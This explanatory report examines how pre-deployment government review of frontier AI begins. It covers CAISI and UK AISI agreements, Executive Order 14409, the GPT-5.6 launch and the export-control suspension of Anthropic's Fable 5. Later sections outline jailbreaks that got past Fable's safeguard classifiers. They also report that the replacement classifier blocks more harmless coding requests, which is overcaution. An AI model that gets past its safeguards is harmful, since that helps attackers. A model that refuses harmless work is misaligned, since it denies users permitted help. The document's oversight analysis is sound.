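# Who initiates pre-deployment government review of frontier AI systems

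## What is pre-deployment review, and in what ways can it start?

Pre-deployment review is the examination of an artificial intelligence (AI) model, by or for a government, before the developer releases it. It covers frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability yet reached, such as the largest systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Two public bodies do much of the testing: the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, the US Commerce Department's standards institute. They mainly look for abilities that could do serious damage if misused, such as helping someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon.

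A pre-deployment review can start when a developer offers its model, when officials ask for it, or when a law requires either the developer or the government to act. How reviews start strongly affects which models a government sees and how far along in development they are when it sees them.

### The stages of a frontier model

A developer first trains the model by running enormous quantities of text, code and images through a neural network and adjusting the network's internal numbers, called parameters or "weights", until the output is good. Later rounds of training teach the model to follow instructions and refuse some requests. The result is a very large file, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model.

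The company's own staff usually use a system before customers do. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, call this internal deployment and define it as making a system available only within the organization that developed it. Staff often use a version with fewer restrictions than the one customers get. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and internal systems that can read the company's private code, write experimental code and launch training runs. An external chatbot doesn't have this access to the company's servers.

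Next, or sometimes at the same time, the developer may give access to selected partners, such as a few customers, outside researchers, or perhaps a government laboratory. The line between this stage and the previous one is blurry because definitions of "internal" vary. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) collects several that do not quite agree. Meta's is limited to models that only its own personnel can use, while another also includes models shared with a few outside experts. A model that a dozen outside testers can use is therefore internal under one definition but not the other, which matters a good deal if a legal duty depends on the term.

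General release follows, typically through an app or through an interface that other companies' software can call. The weights stay on servers that the developer controls, so the developer can still add a filter, cut off an abusive customer or withdraw the model. If the developer instead publishes the weights, anyone can copy the open-weight model, alter it and run it without the developer's knowledge, and nobody can recall it. A reviewer who finds something alarming a week after general release is already late, but the developer can still respond. If the weights have been public for that week, there may be little left to do except prepare for the consequences.

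Many models skip stages or stop partway. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, withheld its model Mythos over cybersecurity risks (Hatheway, 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*). Other models may only ever be used inside the company, which *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* treats as a separate category.

"Pre-deployment" is therefore a slightly misleading name. In practice it means before release outside the company, which may already have been using the model for some time. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appear to have been used internally in this way before release, according to the same work. It is unclear whether anyone examines models thoroughly before internal use begins. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal deployment, suggests that companies test internal systems less systematically than released ones and so tend to discover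 faults only after something has failed, but it notes that outsiders know too little to be sure.

Waiting until just before release to review a model matters fairly little if the reviewer is worried about strangers misusing it, because until then the only users are employees the company knows, in an environment it controls. But if the worry is what a capable system might do with broad permissions, or what it might help to build, the review comes after the risky period has begun. Kwon and Casper emphasize this second concern. They argue that internal use affects everything released later, because companies use their best systems to design the next ones.

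### What a reviewer does with a model

The reviewer needs access to the model, normally through a connection the developer opens. Staff then give the model batches of tasks with known answers, have specialists try to get dangerous help from it, and compare what it achieves with what people achieve without it. They report to the developer, other parts of government, or both. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced arrangements of this sort with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements provide for evaluation before and after public release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), and developers may hand over versions with safeguards reduced or removed.

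That last provision matters because testers need a version of the model without refusals to measure its underlying ability. If a model has learned to refuse questions about pathogens, a tester who asks about them learns that the refusals work, but not how much the model knows or what a user could get from it after bypassing them. So two agencies can both say that they "tested" the same model and have learned quite different things about it.

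A government can test a product with or without a law behind it, whereas notification and approval are legal duties on the company. A notification duty requires the company to tell the regulator that a product exists or soon will, and to hand over certain facts. The company does not have to wait for an answer unless the rule also imposes a waiting period, and the regulator does not have to test anything. An approval requirement bans release until the regulator approves it. Approval nearly always involves some scrutiny of evidence, but that evidence may come entirely from the company's own tests. A country could therefore require notification without any government testing, or test extensively without having the power to stop a launch.

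### Three triggers and the questions behind them

Reviews are commonly sorted by what triggers them: the developer submits the model, the government acts on its own initiative, or a mandatory rule applies. This list is useful, but it mixes who starts a review with why they start it. A mandatory rule is a reason for either the developer or the government to act.

The trigger for drug approval can correctly be described as either a submission or a rule. The company compiles and submits the application, but it does so because the law bans sale without approval. These descriptions answer different questions, so it is clearer to ask separately who makes the first move, whether that move is compulsory, and whether release may go ahead without the review.

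| Who moves first | Is the move compulsory? | May the product go out, or the activity go on, without the review? | Familiar example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | No | Yes | A developer gives CAISI an unreleased model under a voluntary agreement |
| Company | Yes | Yes | A cosmetics maker in the European Union files product details on an official portal, then sells without waiting for permission |
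| Company | Yes, for anyone who wants to sell | No | A drug company applies for approval of a new medicine |
| Government | No | Yes | A food inspector buys a packet from a supermarket shelf and tests it |
| Government | No | No | A customs officer picks out a container and holds it until the search is over |
| Government | Yes | Yes | US federal inspectors make the visits that the law prescribes to a working mine |
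| Government | Yes | No | A government inspector examines each carcass at a US slaughterhouse before the meat can be sold |

The table has seven rows, not the eight that three yes-or-no questions would give, because one combination is effectively the same as the drug case. In that combination, a company starts the review purely by choice but may not release without it. Nobody orders a company to apply for approval of a medicine, but it can't sell the medicine without approval. A ban on release without review therefore makes starting the review compulsory in practice, whether or not any statute requires the company to apply. However, a company can have a strict duty to notify the government and still be free to launch the same day.

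Arguments about AI review often confuse these questions. "Mandatory testing", for example, may mean that developers must hand over models, that an agency must test them, or that nothing may launch until the tests are done. In early May 2026, the Trump administration was considering a plan to vet models before release. Hatheway, citing press reports, says one option would have put intelligence and cybersecurity officials in charge of the review without necessarily letting them block a model. (The administration later issued Executive Order 14409, which selects models using a classified test of cyber capability.) Hatheway objects that review without consequence is not meaningful oversight. That is probably too strong, because a review that cannot stop a launch may still give the developer time to fix a weakness, or the government time to patch systems the model could attack, even though the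 developer decides what follows from a bad result.

### Authorities that wait and authorities that look

Scholars of law and politics have been writing about the first of these questions, who starts the process, for half a century. In "The Mobilization of Law" (1973), the sociologist Donald Black asked how a legal system gets its cases. *Mobilizing Private Law* (Lempert, 1976) sets out Black's distinction between reactive and proactive mobilization. Mobilization is reactive when a citizen's complaint starts the process, as when police answer an emergency call, and proactive when officials act without a complaint, as when police on patrol stop a car.

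Lempert thought the scheme too simple, and two of his reasons carry over to AI. One is that "reactive" covers different situations. A lawsuit may begin with an aggrieved person looking for a lawyer or a lawyer looking for aggrieved people. The state waits in both situations, but far more cases arrive when lawyers seek out clients. Black would likewise call an agency that receives voluntarily submitted models reactive, whether it just waits for submissions or courts developers, signs standing agreements and makes submission quick and cheap.

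Lempert's other reason is that law can affect what people do before there is any case. Two parties to a contract may settle because their lawyers have guessed what a court would decide. On Black's account, no case exists until someone files suit, but Lempert would say that the parties have already mobilized the law. Similarly, a developer may strengthen a model's safeguards because it expects a review next month, and a count of completed reviews would not capture this effect.

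Political scientists have a parallel pair of terms. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) contrasts "police patrols" with "fire alarms" as ways for the US Congress to oversee executive agencies. *Congressional Oversight Manual* (Wilhelm, Garvey and Davis, 2021), a guide for members of Congress, defines both terms and gives an example of each. In police-patrol oversight, Congress examines a sample of what agencies do, on its own initiative, to find and discourage violations. The yearly budget hearings are an example. In fire-alarm oversight, Congress sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups inspect agencies' decisions, complain and seek a remedy. The manual's example is from 2014, when Congress responded after the press and an inspector general reported long waits for care, and deaths among waiting patients, at veterans' hospitals.

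Alarms are economical because many outsiders can watch more closely than a legislature could, and they do so at their own expense. Scholars have disagreed about how far either kind of oversight solves the basic problem that the supervised party knows more than the supervisor. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, describe one school that expects experts to mislead the legislators who rely on them, so that delegating a decision amounts to abdicating it. Another school points to how much oversight legislators carry out and assumes it is enough.

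A more specific weakness of the fire alarm for unreleased AI models is that few people are in a position to raise it. Once a model is on the market, users report problems, researchers test it, journalists write about it and competitors analyze it. Kwon and Casper list these signals and observe that a purely internal system produces none of them. Before release, an alarm can come only from an employee, one of the few outsiders with early access, or the company itself. A company that voluntarily submits its own model fits neither Black's complainant nor the fire alarm very well, because both involve reporting on someone else. Careful developers may well volunteer, but officials looking for problems most want to find the less careful ones.

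Reviews that officials initiate also have a difficulty, because officials need to know where to look. Under the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in September 2025, officials could demand a developer's code, data and weights. Kwon and Casper point out that they would first have to know which company to ask. This legal power is less useful when officials can see no sign that there is something to review.

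### Coverage

One way to compare arrangements is by coverage, the share of the systems needing review that a government reviews before release. The same facts can easily produce several different figures for coverage.

In a hypothetical year, developers build 20 models that need review by some agreed standard, and they submit 12. The reviewer receives 9 of these before release and 3 after. For 6 of the 9, it gets enough access and time to test properly. For the other 3, it gets, say, two days with a version that refuses most of the questions.

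| What counts as reviewed | Models | Share of the 20 |
|---|---|---|
| The developer submitted it at some point | 12 | 60% |
| The developer submitted it before release | 9 | 45% |
| The reviewer also had enough access and time | 6 | 30% |

The 60 per cent figure includes three models that the reviewer received only after release, so strictly it does not measure coverage. Choosing between 45 and 30 per cent is harder, because the developer and the reviewer may disagree about whether a review had "enough access and time". An agency that looks only at its own files could report 75 per cent, higher than any figure in the table, because 9 of the 12 models it received arrived before release. That figure is accurate but leaves out the 8 models the agency never received.

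The 20 is less reliable than the numbers above it because someone has to decide which systems needed review. Lempert described a similar problem in research on legal services. Surveys measured people's "legal need" against a checklist of problems written in advance, so they missed needs that were not on the list and overstated some that were. A list of AI models that need review could likewise leave out, for example, a small model that is unusually capable at chemistry and include a large, harmless one. It would also leave out any model its compiler had never heard of. If developers in the invented year had another 10 powerful models in purely internal use, the strictest figure would drop from 30 per cent to 20, and no one outside the companies would be able to tell.

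Models also change. Kwon and Casper stress that companies can continually retrain and reconnect internal systems, without the fixed versions that customers demand, so an assessment soon goes out of date. If the developers substantially retrained 2 of the 6 properly tested models between the test and the launch, the reviewer would have tested 4 of the original 20 in the form that people used.

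## How does review start when developers volunteer their models?

CAISI said that by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models, including some unreleased state-of-the-art models. This suggests that companies bring models to the US government fairly regularly, although no law requires them to. The count doesn't show what share of frontier models CAISI evaluates.

### The agreements with CAISI and UK AISI

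OpenAI and Anthropic were the first to volunteer. They have offered models for pre-deployment testing since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. President Biden's executive order on AI had created CAISI, then called the US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute, as a small unit to write standards and test models before release (Sanger, 2026, *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*).

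The Trump administration kept the unit under its new name and renegotiated the partnerships to fit the commerce secretary's instructions and its own AI Action Plan. On 5 May 2026 NIST announced the new terms and agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of companies with announced agreements to five. The White House had until then favored rapid innovation without guardrails, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the agreements a sharp change. Later that month CNN (2026) reported that the announcement was no longer on the Commerce Department's website. It is on NIST's own site, and it is unclear why it disappeared from the department's.

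Under these agreements, a developer gives CAISI access to the model, often with safeguards reduced or removed, and shares information about it. Evaluators from other parts of government may take part, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists from several agencies, regularly gives feedback. CAISI can also test in classified environments, where staff can presumably use questions too sensitive to show the company. NIST describes any improvements developers make afterwards as voluntary, and it announced no requirement that they submit every model or delay a launch until testing ends.

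UK AISI also relies on developers agreeing to give it access before release, and no British statute lets it demand a model or delay a launch. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart published joint pre-deployment tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Sanger calls the British body far larger and more powerful than CAISI, which he describes as a bit player in current debates. If he is right, that power comes from its staff and standing, because both bodies can only ask for a model, and the developer can refuse.

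### Executive Order 14409, step by step

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which added a second route alongside the CAISI agreements. Section 3, which covers models before release, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to produce a classified test and a voluntary framework for dealing with developers.

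The process begins when officials develop a classified benchmark of advanced cyber capability and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's assistant for science and technology, the head of CISA and others from the Department of War. It is somewhat unclear whether "such a determination" means setting the threshold or applying it to a particular model, but the order names nobody else to do either. The Commerce Department, which has the existing testing agreements, does not decide which models are covered. It has a consulting role, through NIST, in the section as a whole but is not listed among those consulted on this determination.

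A developer can then ask the government whether a model it is building meets the designation. The developer cannot easily tell alone because the benchmark is secret, although officials may share assessments with developers "as appropriate". Section 3 contains no procedure for a model whose developer never asks.

If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The framework is supposed to protect the company's secrets during this time through rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. The developer and the government may also choose together which partners get early access, to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Elsewhere in the order, Trump tells officials to help organizations such as rural hospitals, community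 banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. Early access is therefore partly meant to give defenders a head start, as well as to check the model for dangers.

The order sets no standard that a model must pass and attaches no consequence to a bad result. Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. Officials therefore cannot cite section 3 as their authority for such a requirement, but the section does not ban one, and a later clause preserves whatever powers agencies already have under other laws.

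The 30-day period in the order comes before release to other trusted partners, which may happen well before the public gets the model. Press accounts often get this wrong. Fortune (2026), for example, described early access for up to 30 days "before broader release". If a developer plans to give a model to selected banks on 1 October and to everyone on 1 November, the government's access could begin on 1 September, two months before the public launch. When Trump signed the order, Anthropic was giving Mythos only to selected partners, and it said that day that it had added another 150 organizations, according to Newsday. If the period were counted back from public release, a model distributed this way could spread to hundreds of organizations without the period ever starting.

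The order's threshold concerns only cyber capability. A model that could give serious help to someone making a pathogen, but was mediocre at breaking into computers, would not be a covered frontier model. Its developer could still take it to CAISI, whose agreements cover national security risks more broadly. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes covered frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed today's best, which is a reasonable definition of a frontier model but not the order's test.

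### The framework that the White House did not publish

The administration met its deadline. On 3 August an official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House went over the framework with companies the next day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to release the text and that the order did not require it to.

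Almost everything outsiders know comes from unnamed people who attended or heard about the meetings. Their description, in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, differs from the order in several ways.

| | Executive Order 14409 | The framework, as Axios' sources describe it |
|---|---|---|
| Which models count | Those above a classified threshold of cyber capability | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, neither of them clearly defined |
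| Open-weight models | No separate treatment | Excluded, with a statement that nothing restricts them after release |
| When the government looks | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | A 30-day review before release, on a version as close as possible to the public one |
| Who is involved | The NSA Director makes the determination, after consulting others | Officials from several parts of the administration, with no single office in charge |

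If the sources are right, the framework is broader than the order because it covers national security risks other than cyber risks, but narrower because it leaves out open-weight models. The preference for nearly finished versions means officials would test something very close to what people will use, which avoids the problem of a model changing after its review. But the review would come when the developer has the least time to change the model.

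According to the same sources, during the review developers would limit employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs of who used it. These are substantial demands for a voluntary scheme, and a company must decide whether to accept them before it knows what officials might ask for next.

Even companies at the August meeting had little to work from. Officials had shared an earlier draft and received the industry's proposed changes, but they did not let anyone at the meeting scan or photograph the final document, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September. People involved were relying largely on memory and still did not know how to approach the government, who would review the models, or how to tell whether a model was covered. According to one source, the definition was roughly that developers would know a new frontier model when they were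 making one. If that is right, the classified threshold does little to start a review in practice, because a company first has to guess that its model is covered.

Companies outside the meeting were worse off. Semafor had expected the framework to mirror evaluations already under way, but noted that a company that had not been briefed might have to decide whether to opt in without seeing the terms. According to Axios' sources, many companies with less advanced systems will probably fall outside the framework, so the problem is most serious for a developer just behind the leaders that makes an unexpectedly large advance.

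There is a decent case for keeping part of this secret. Publishing the details of an offensive cyber benchmark could help attackers evaluate or improve their own systems, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The article also noted that full secrecy stops customers, researchers and smaller developers from checking whether officials apply the rules consistently. Security is a reason to withhold the test questions and perhaps the threshold. It is much harder to see why it should be a reason to withhold the address developers write to, which offices take part or how long they have.

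On 1 September the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued four federal bodies under the Freedom of Information Act for the framework's text, the names of participating companies and the legal basis, as it explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The government soon produced 132 pages, which were almost entirely blacked out, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers among the questions outsiders could not answer. There has been no sign of publication since.

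### How GPT-5.6 reached the public

The best-documented case of voluntary review under the new policy happened before the framework existed. OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before its launch on 26 June, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed it at the White House in early June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI therefore initiated the review by previewing its plans and the model's capabilities.

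The Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, both part of the White House, then asked OpenAI to restrict the launch to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), which cited one source, called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. The Information reported that Altman told staff about the limited launch on 24 June and gave the government's request as the reason. He thought complying was the best way to get the model widely released soon.

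Accounts differ on how much control officials had over the list of partners. In its launch announcement, OpenAI described "a small group of trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean only that it sent officials a list. Axios reported that the government had to approve each customer, that the launch reached only about 20 partners, and that these restrictions were more severe than OpenAI had expected. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* went further, citing one unnamed source who claimed that officials had cautioned OpenAI against releasing the model without approval. These accounts leave unclear whether OpenAI was consulting the government or needed its permission, and neither side has published the correspondence.

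OpenAI kept testing the model and working with its partners during the preview. On 8 July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch, and OpenAI confirmed that GPT-5.6 would become generally available the next day. The restricted period had lasted 13 days. A White House official disputed that the administration had cleared the launch, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

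OpenAI started the examination by showing officials the model, and the government then initiated the restriction. The government could make a precise request before launch because OpenAI had told it what was coming. A developer that expects disclosure to lead to restriction again has a reason to disclose less or to disclose later, although OpenAI continued to cooperate.

### Is this licensing in all but name?

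Critics with quite different politics have called the arrangement a licensing system. The left-leaning Center for American Progress concedes that no single step created one but argues that the steps together did. Trump signed an order that disclaimed licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's Fable and Mythos off the market. Two weeks after that, OpenAI limited the launch of a model at the government's request, then released it widely once the administration was satisfied. On this view, the action against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer, and OpenAI's consent is little evidence that the review was voluntary, because OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a competitor.

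The center accepts government power over dangerous models. It concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict models, with disclosure and court review. It objects to discretion exercised in secret. A president could approve one company's model and hold back a rival's, or give one political party early access as a "trusted partner" and refuse the other, and outsiders might never find out.

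On the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) makes a related complaint. Its author predicted when Trump signed the order that it would turn into involuntary licensing, and considered the prediction confirmed by 26 June. The paper's main practical objection is that nobody, including the administration, knows what a developer must do to get a license. It says the administration had not worked out what safety standards would make it comfortable with a broad release of a model as capable as Mythos.

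The administration says that the order authorizes no license and that testing and meetings are voluntary. There is legal support for this. The order invokes no statute that would allow mandatory licensing, and Just Security, a law and policy site, argued that the president could not lawfully have created such licensing without an existing statute or a new one from Congress. It also argued that courts would quickly stop an attempt.

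Industry's answer is more mixed than the administration's. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order in June, Newsday reported. OpenAI presented its own limited launch as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's situation, according to Fortune. But Altman introduced the launch as "bad news", and OpenAI said it did not want this kind of access process to become the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, developers and businesses. These statements could come from either a company that agreed voluntarily but disliked the process or one that did not feel able to refuse.

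Legally, the developer initiates review voluntarily and may release its model without it. Critics claim that in practice a leading developer cannot launch over an official's objection. The GPT-5.6 case is decent evidence that the government can delay a launch by asking. It is weaker evidence of a licensing system, because it involved a single model and a delay of under two weeks, with no published criteria, application or formal decision. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that the lack of criteria makes things worse, since a developer cannot comply with unwritten requirements. A much better test would be a case in which a developer declined such a request and released its model anyway.

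The legal argument is also only partly reassuring to a developer, because officials who cannot require a license may still have other powers, including export controls, that can take a model off the market. A court might eventually rule for the company, but even a few months' delay is long compared with the commercial life of a frontier model.

"Licensing" is also misleading because a licensing rule applies to everyone who wants to sell, including companies the regulator has never heard of, whereas informal pressure works on companies that officials already know and meet. The current arrangement could therefore be close to compulsory for a few leading developers and have no effect on a company that never gets in touch. In May, the James Madison Institute warned that a regulatory choke point would become a political tool for later administrations. It preferred to build on voluntary sharing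 with CAISI a few weeks before release, which would need no new law but could still miss companies that never get in touch.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, whose AI business includes the former xAI. Microsoft, which has a CAISI agreement, did not sign. Meta and Nvidia signed, although neither was among the five companies with announced CAISI agreements in May.

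Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes four layers of control that the companies promised. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and makes sure that they do not break into other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and fixes problems. An outside auditor assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the board reads the audit reports and enforces remedies. Sanger reports that the companies also promised to embed outside experts in the development process who can raise the alarm if they see something going wrong.

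At a meeting on 3 December the administration and the companies set dates, which CNA (2026) reported from a White House statement:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have the independent board committee meet to review compliance.

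The Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding". According to the libertarian Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, it may have more than moral force, because the Federal Trade Commission could act against a company that breaks a public promise. Ben Buchanan, who helped write similar pledges that companies made to the Biden administration in 2023, told Sanger that those who drafted them knew even then that voluntary pledges would not be enough. Sanger is also doubtful, arguing that the layered safeguards of recent years had already failed, since companies discovered nearly all of the summer's incidents of misbehaving AI agents only afterwards.

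A company could keep every promise without submitting to government review. It chooses its own auditor, who needs no government license, and the reports go to a committee of its own board. Cato sees this free choice as an advantage because it avoids the rigidity of government licensing, and a good auditor inside the company may well see more than a government tester with a few weeks of access. But the auditor assesses the company's controls, and none of the dates depends on the release of a model, so a company could meet all of the December and January milestones without showing an official any model.

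## What happens when a government acts on its own initiative?

In 2026 the US government intervened in two ways that did not depend on a developer coming forward. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after their release. CAISI also tested several Chinese models that anyone could download. Nearly all of these models were already public when officials acted.

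### How the government took Fable 5 off the market

In the weeks before Fable 5 launched, the US government, UK AISI, private organizations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic also told the government several times about the planned release, and officials did not object. This second account is less certain because it comes from an unnamed source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

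Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two models share the same underlying system. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners, for use in defensive cybersecurity.

On the same day, Xander Davies, who leads the UK AISI team that attacks models to find their weaknesses, posted that his colleagues had made "substantial progress" toward a universal jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards across a wide range of tasks. According to the post, quoted in SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026), the team extracted malicious answers to single questions within a few hours of getting access. After two more days, it could sometimes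 get the model to take several steps of a malicious task. Since Davies posted this on launch day, the team almost certainly found the weakness before the public had the model.

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a report in which its researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' unnamed sources, but it is unclear what they reported. Amazon said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details.

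Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without describing the threat. The formal letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., restricted access by any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening.

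On 26 June, Commerce sent a second letter exempting certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the controls on Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Bove reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) that over 100 US companies and federal agencies could then use Mythos. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, the company says, blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

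### How serious was the jailbreak?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, publicly gave the government's side. He said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak that allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, and the company refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents his account alongside Anthropic's. An unnamed source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had taken the warning seriously.

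Anthropic described something much milder. On 12 June it said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a technique that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which Anthropic published after reviewing Amazon's report, says Fable had identified several software vulnerabilities and had written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 were among those that found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, down to its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit.

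This is the most specific evidence that either side has published, although Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a great deal of money at stake. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report, which Anthropic had given her, and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with it. Anthropic has the better case on the narrow question of whether the technique got Fable to do anything that other models could not.

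The government has a stronger argument than the one Sacks made. Fable's underlying system is Mythos, which Anthropic considers better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, so Anthropic could release Fable to the public only with safeguards. Officials might reasonably worry about what else could get through a gap in those safeguards, even if the first outputs to get through were ordinary. Anthropic answers that it had deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and that the jailbreak unblocked only requests within that margin.

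Outsiders will find that answer hard to judge, because Anthropic and the government both cite CAISI in support of what look like opposite conclusions. Anthropic says that CAISI researchers tested the safeguards before and after the fix and agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reported that when members pressed him on who had done the evaluation, he pointed to CAISI.

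Politics may also have played a part. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year after the company refused to allow some military uses of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order. An administration official told Axios that the government left other developers alone because none of their models had reached the level of Mythos. Both explanations could be partly true.

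### A license requirement for one company

Commerce used an "is informed" letter. Under the export regulations, its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can use such a letter to tell one company, in confidence, that it now needs a license for a particular kind of export. The requirement applies immediately, and BIS does not have to publish a draft rule for comment first. Kessler told the committee that BIS also does not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, although they review ordinary license applications.

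BIS had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the Anthropic order the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

Export controls can apply inside the United States as well as abroad. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national in California, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. US citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign nationals, so the letter did not cover them. This makes it an odd response to a jailbreak, because an American criminal could legally have kept using Fable while a British hospital could not. Anthropic shut Fable down completely only because it could not tell which users were foreign nationals, and a company with thorough identity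 checks might have kept serving Americans.

The letter cited two legal grounds. One is a provision for interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule about exports that might end up with military intelligence services in listed countries, including China and Russia. Commerce applied that rule to every foreign national worldwide. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also notes that Commerce did not explain in the letter which military-intelligence uses the models would serve.

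A bigger doubt is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The user sends a prompt and gets an answer, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote access to cloud software as outside its controls. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the controls to such access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

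Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can put huge numbers of questions to a model and train its own system on the answers, so access gives away some of the technology. The Harvard essay counters that the regulations exclude the machine-readable form of ordinary software from the deemed-export rule, even though a determined engineer can sometimes recover the source code from it. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) makes a broader case for the government, arguing that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is the kind of capability they exist to govern. This is a good reason for Commerce to have this power, but it is weaker evidence that Commerce already had it.

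Anthropic had very little procedural protection. Its only notice was a day of phone calls, and it says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic complied and negotiated, and neither of its public statements mentioned an appeal. One of its customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside, and the government lifted the controls a week later. Transformer's opinion piece *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* criticizes the administration for using the least accountable instrument it had instead of its own voluntary framework.

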